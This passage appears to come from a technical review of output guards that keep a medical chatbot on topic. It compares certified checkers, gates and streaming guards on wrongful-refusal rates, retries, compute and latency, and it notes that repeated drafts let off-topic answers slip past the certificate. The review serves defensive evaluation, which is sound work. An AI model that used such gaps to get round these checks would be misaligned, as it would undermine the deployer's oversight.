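| PRISM, gradient ascent | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, NPO | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM, DPO | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM, classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

In the original test, a limit of 10⁻⁵ lowered the benchmark score by 6.7 points, a loss of about 9% of the items that Llama got right. At the same limit, VALID refused about 15% of all in-domain answers. If both figures come from the same 1,000 items, VALID would have refused about 31% of the answers that Llama got wrong, so the drop in benchmark score understates how often it refuses in-domain answers. At a 15% refusal rate, a health chatbot that received 9,500 in-domain requests would refuse about 1,425 of them.

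A limit of 10⁻⁵ is also much looser than the 10⁻⁹ that Emde and colleagues suggest for a service with ten requests a second. The score at 10⁻⁹ must lie between 47.7% and 66.7%, probably nearer 47.7%.

Results were weaker on the medical parts of MMLU, whose exam-question style the guide had not learned. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1 and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. It was low even at ε = 1, a limit that rules nothing out, because bringing the loosest limit in the sample down to 1 required a threshold that rejected many good exam answers.

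### Why one answer in the sample can be so expensive

The cost of a certificate depends on how well the guide predicts the out-of-domain answers in the sample. Let b be the number of bits per token that the guide assigns to one such answer of N tokens, so that G(y) = 2^(−bN). A low b means that the guide finds the answer easy to predict. With one try, the limit on this answer is 2^(N(k − b)), and getting it down to ε requires

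k ≤ b − log₂(1/ε)/N.

The answer in the sample that gives the lowest value sets the threshold for every patient. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer that sets the threshold | b | N | k for 10⁻⁵ | k for 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hard for the guide to predict | 7 | 12 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Short, easier to predict | 5 | 12 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Long, easier to predict | 5 | 100 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

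Adding one short answer that the guide predicts better can lower k by two bits, and many proper answers may then fail. Tightening the limit from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers k by another 1.4 bits per token when the worst answer is short, but hardly at all when it is long. A threshold that was stricter only for short answers might therefore give the same certificate with fewer wrongful refusals. Emde and colleagues propose learning a threshold that depends on length in a more complicated way, but they have not tried it.

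### Two results for the same guide

Zhang and colleagues used the guide Emde's team had released, and the unrestricted scores in the two tests differ by less than a point, so the gap must come almost entirely from the second check. In the rerun, VALID at 10⁻⁵ rejected the written answers to 56% of the items Llama got right, compared with 9% in the original test.

The out-of-domain sample is the most likely cause. The original sample contained only general knowledge answers from SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues used a broader mixture in their other experiments, which included synthetic chatbot answers. VALID's guide had trained on some of Llama's medical answers, so a similar chatbot's prose may be fairly easy for it to predict on any subject. The size of the loss also fits VALID's result with real chatbot conversations as the sample, where any limit below 1 led it to refuse more than half of proper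 answers.

But they do not say which sample determined the certificate in the rerun. They also warn that some medical answers may have remained in the synthetic data after filtering, and a single one could lower the threshold for all 1,000 items. The classifier's score is evidence against this explanation, since a medical answer in the sample should have worsened that score too. But the classifier may have identified the remaining medical answers as machine-written. It is also unclear whether both teams used the same version of Llama-3-8B, and a difference in version would affect every likelihood ratio.

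Both results can be right for their own samples. Testing both guides on both samples, and publishing the answer that set each threshold, would resolve most of the disagreement. People can type anything into a public health chatbot, so a sample of varied conversations seems more relevant to it than one of encyclopedia questions, and the deployer should not count on the original 66.7%.

Gradient ascent did about as well in the rerun as VALID had in the original test. This result is encouraging, but the method's training included off-topic text that probably resembled the sample. The other two PRISM guides that kept a language model's likelihoods were at best slightly better than VALID at 10⁻⁵.

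The classifier's identical scores at both limits mean less than they seem to, because one could claim any exponent for a judge that separates the sample perfectly. PubMedQA@ε also suits the classifier unusually well, because the benchmark uses existing answers, and the classifier wrongly refused far more of Llama's answers.

### Trying again after a rejection

VALID can recover some lost answers by having the generalist model write another draft. For a given prompt, let φ be the probability that a draft fails the test. If the drafts are independent, the system abstains with probability φ^T and writes

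(1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ)

drafts on average. With a 30% chance of rejection and five tries, it abstains 0.24% of the time and needs about 1.4 drafts. The certified limit becomes five times looser. The deployer can cancel that by lowering k slightly, by about 0.02 bits if the answer that sets the threshold has 100 tokens.

The measured benefit was much smaller. When Emde and colleagues tried up to five drafts, wrongful refusals roughly halved for thresholds above 2. The benefit was probably limited because φ varies between questions. Suppose VALID rejects every draft for 5% of proper questions and about 5% of drafts for the other questions. With one try, it would refuse about 10% of proper questions. With up to five tries, it would still refuse the 5% whose drafts it always rejects, but it would answer nearly all the others.

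Repeated tries also depend on the drafts being different. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and near zero the model almost always picks the likeliest one. The second draft is then the same as the first and fails the same test. A health service may well want a low temperature because it makes the chatbot more predictable. But a low temperature would also push L(y | x) for the chosen answer towards 1. Because the certificate requires the probabilities actually used for drawing, the log ratio would rise and more answers would fail.

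Another drawback, which neither team measured, is that a question about rental income also gets five tries. The table uses assumed draft failure rates of 30% for a proper question and 90% for an off-topic one.

| Tries allowed | Proper question refused | Off-topic question answered | Drafts, proper | Drafts, off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 27% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
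| 5 | 0.24% | 41% | 1.4 | 4.1 |

The rise would be smaller than this if φ also varies between off-topic questions. The domain certificate does not show this rise because it limits the probability of each exact answer separately. Zhang and colleagues recommend as many tries as the acceptable delay allows, since the number hardly affects the certificate. That recommendation seems wrong for a deployer who wants to prevent tax advice in any wording. They should measure the off-topic acceptance rate at each number of tries before choosing one.

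Emde and colleagues also suggest replacing the yes-or-no test with a random one, which would sometimes accept an answer above the threshold without weakening the certificate. The random test would probably accept few additional long answers. If a 100-token answer exceeds the threshold by 0.1 bits per token, the total excess is 10 bits, and the system could accept it only about once in a thousand tries.

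### Using the specialist on its own

In the sorting experiment, CharTask, a specialist trained only on the domain produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, while the generalist did so 91% to 93% of the time. This is the only direct evidence on whether such a specialist could write the answers instead of only judging them. Emde and colleagues had to train a new specialist for this comparison because VALID's guide cannot respond to a prompt.

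The experiment compares the specialist with the unrestricted generalist but does not test the system that combines them. As a rough estimate, if VALID refused correct and incorrect sequences equally often, the combined system would give more correct sequences than the specialist until its refusal rate reached somewhere between 27% and 35%. By that standard, the 15% refusal rate in the original medical test would be acceptable, but the losses in the rerun would not.

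Unlike advising patients, sorting numbers has one right answer, requires no knowledge of the world, and lets researchers generate unlimited training examples. Both models were also tiny and trained from scratch, so the generalist had none of the broad pretraining that makes Llama useful. For that reason, the gap could be wider in medicine. It could also be narrower, because a deployer could start from a small pretrained model and train it further on medical text.

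A specialist model that writes answers must also take the questions as input, so VALID's proof would not cover it. Such a model may be very unlikely to write tax advice by itself, but that does not guarantee a limit on that probability for every prompt.

### Paying for the checks

A gate in front of the generalist model, such as the one Li and colleagues built, uses the least computing because it stops off-topic requests before the model writes anything. Even a language model can be a fast gate if it writes only one token. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that aims to finish 90% of such calls within 100 milliseconds. The gate model spends most of that time reading its input, but about 93% of the input is a fixed preamble, so the software can store the computation for that part and reuse it.

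A gate is much slower when it reasons before deciding. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a gate that generated arguments for and against each request averaged 0.664 seconds per request, compared with 0.067 seconds for one that answered directly.

VALID's guide takes little computing to run. The computing per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so scoring an answer with the 184-million-parameter guide takes about 2% of the computing that the 8-billion-parameter Llama needs to write it. PRISM's guide has about a billion parameters, so its share is about an eighth. The guide can also score all the tokens in parallel, while Llama has to write them one after another. Neither team reports how long the scoring took.

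The extra drafts use more computing than the scoring. For 10,000 requests, 5% of them off-topic, with up to five tries each and the rejection rates in the last table, VALID would write about 15,600 drafts, compared with 10,000 for an unrestricted chatbot. Adding a gate that caught 95% of the off-topic requests and wrongly refused 1% of the proper ones would reduce this to about 13,500. Most of the remaining extra drafts would come from proper questions whose first draft was rejected. A deployer mainly worried about the bill for off-topic use should therefore start with a gate.

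Consensus sampling needs the most computing of these methods, because the service has to keep several capable models running. With three models and four rounds, a single reply can require four drafts and twelve probability calculations. In the image experiment from Kalai and colleagues, the system abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and 10% with three. It would probably abstain much more often on long written answers. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on tightly constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions. A health service might therefore use the method to decide whether a patient needs a doctor today, but it would be poorly suited to writing the advice that follows.

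### Waiting for the verdict

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying each word as the model produces it, so users can start reading before the answer is finished. In measurements from *ADTGuard* (2026), a model without any guard took about 0.1 seconds to produce its first token after a 1,000-token prompt, but 19.3 seconds to finish a 1,024-token answer.

VALID and consensus sampling check whole answers, so users see nothing until a complete draft has passed. At the speed just given, a 200-token reply about a child's fever would appear after almost 4 seconds. If the first four drafts failed and the fifth passed, the wait would be about 19 seconds, unless the service used more computing power to generate several drafts at once.

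Some newer guards check the answer while the model is writing it. The one in *ADTGuard* added about 12% to the total time and delayed the first token by about 0.02 seconds. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that checks one token while the generator writes the next, so it causes a delay only if it is slower than the generator. It took 22.2 milliseconds per token for a single answer. When it checked 64 answers at once, the time averaged 0.37 milliseconds per token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) adds that if the guard is slower and the software holds back unchecked text, words reach the user at roughly the guard's speed.

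However, a guard that reads partial answers can misjudge them. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that judged an answer again after every sentence. One of them, WildGuard, had an F1 score of 95.4% on complete answers in the paper's own collection, but it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point. Yu and colleagues trained a guard on partial answers and showed users only the sentences it had checked. Across five collections, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. These tests concern harmful content. Off-topic content such as tax advice might be easier to spot early, or harder if the answer opens with two sentences about the patient's operation.

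Checking an answer claim by claim can also reduce the number of drafts a system has to generate. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calls rejecting whole answers "often computationally infeasible" and rewrites only the claim that a guard flags. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the guard flags each independently with a probability of 10%. Only 35% of whole drafts would pass, so the system would need about 2.9 drafts on average. Rewriting single claims would take about 1.1 times the work of one draft. The method's guarantee is statistical and depends on new prompts resembling those used for calibration.

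VALID could in principle stream too. The software would compute the log ratio after every token and release more text only while the ratio stayed below k times the number of tokens so far. With one try, the original proof then applies to every opening passage and to the complete answer. But the answer would have to pass at every point instead of once at the end, so the name of a rare disease in the first sentence could stop it. The service also could not start a new draft, because the patient would already have read part of the old one.
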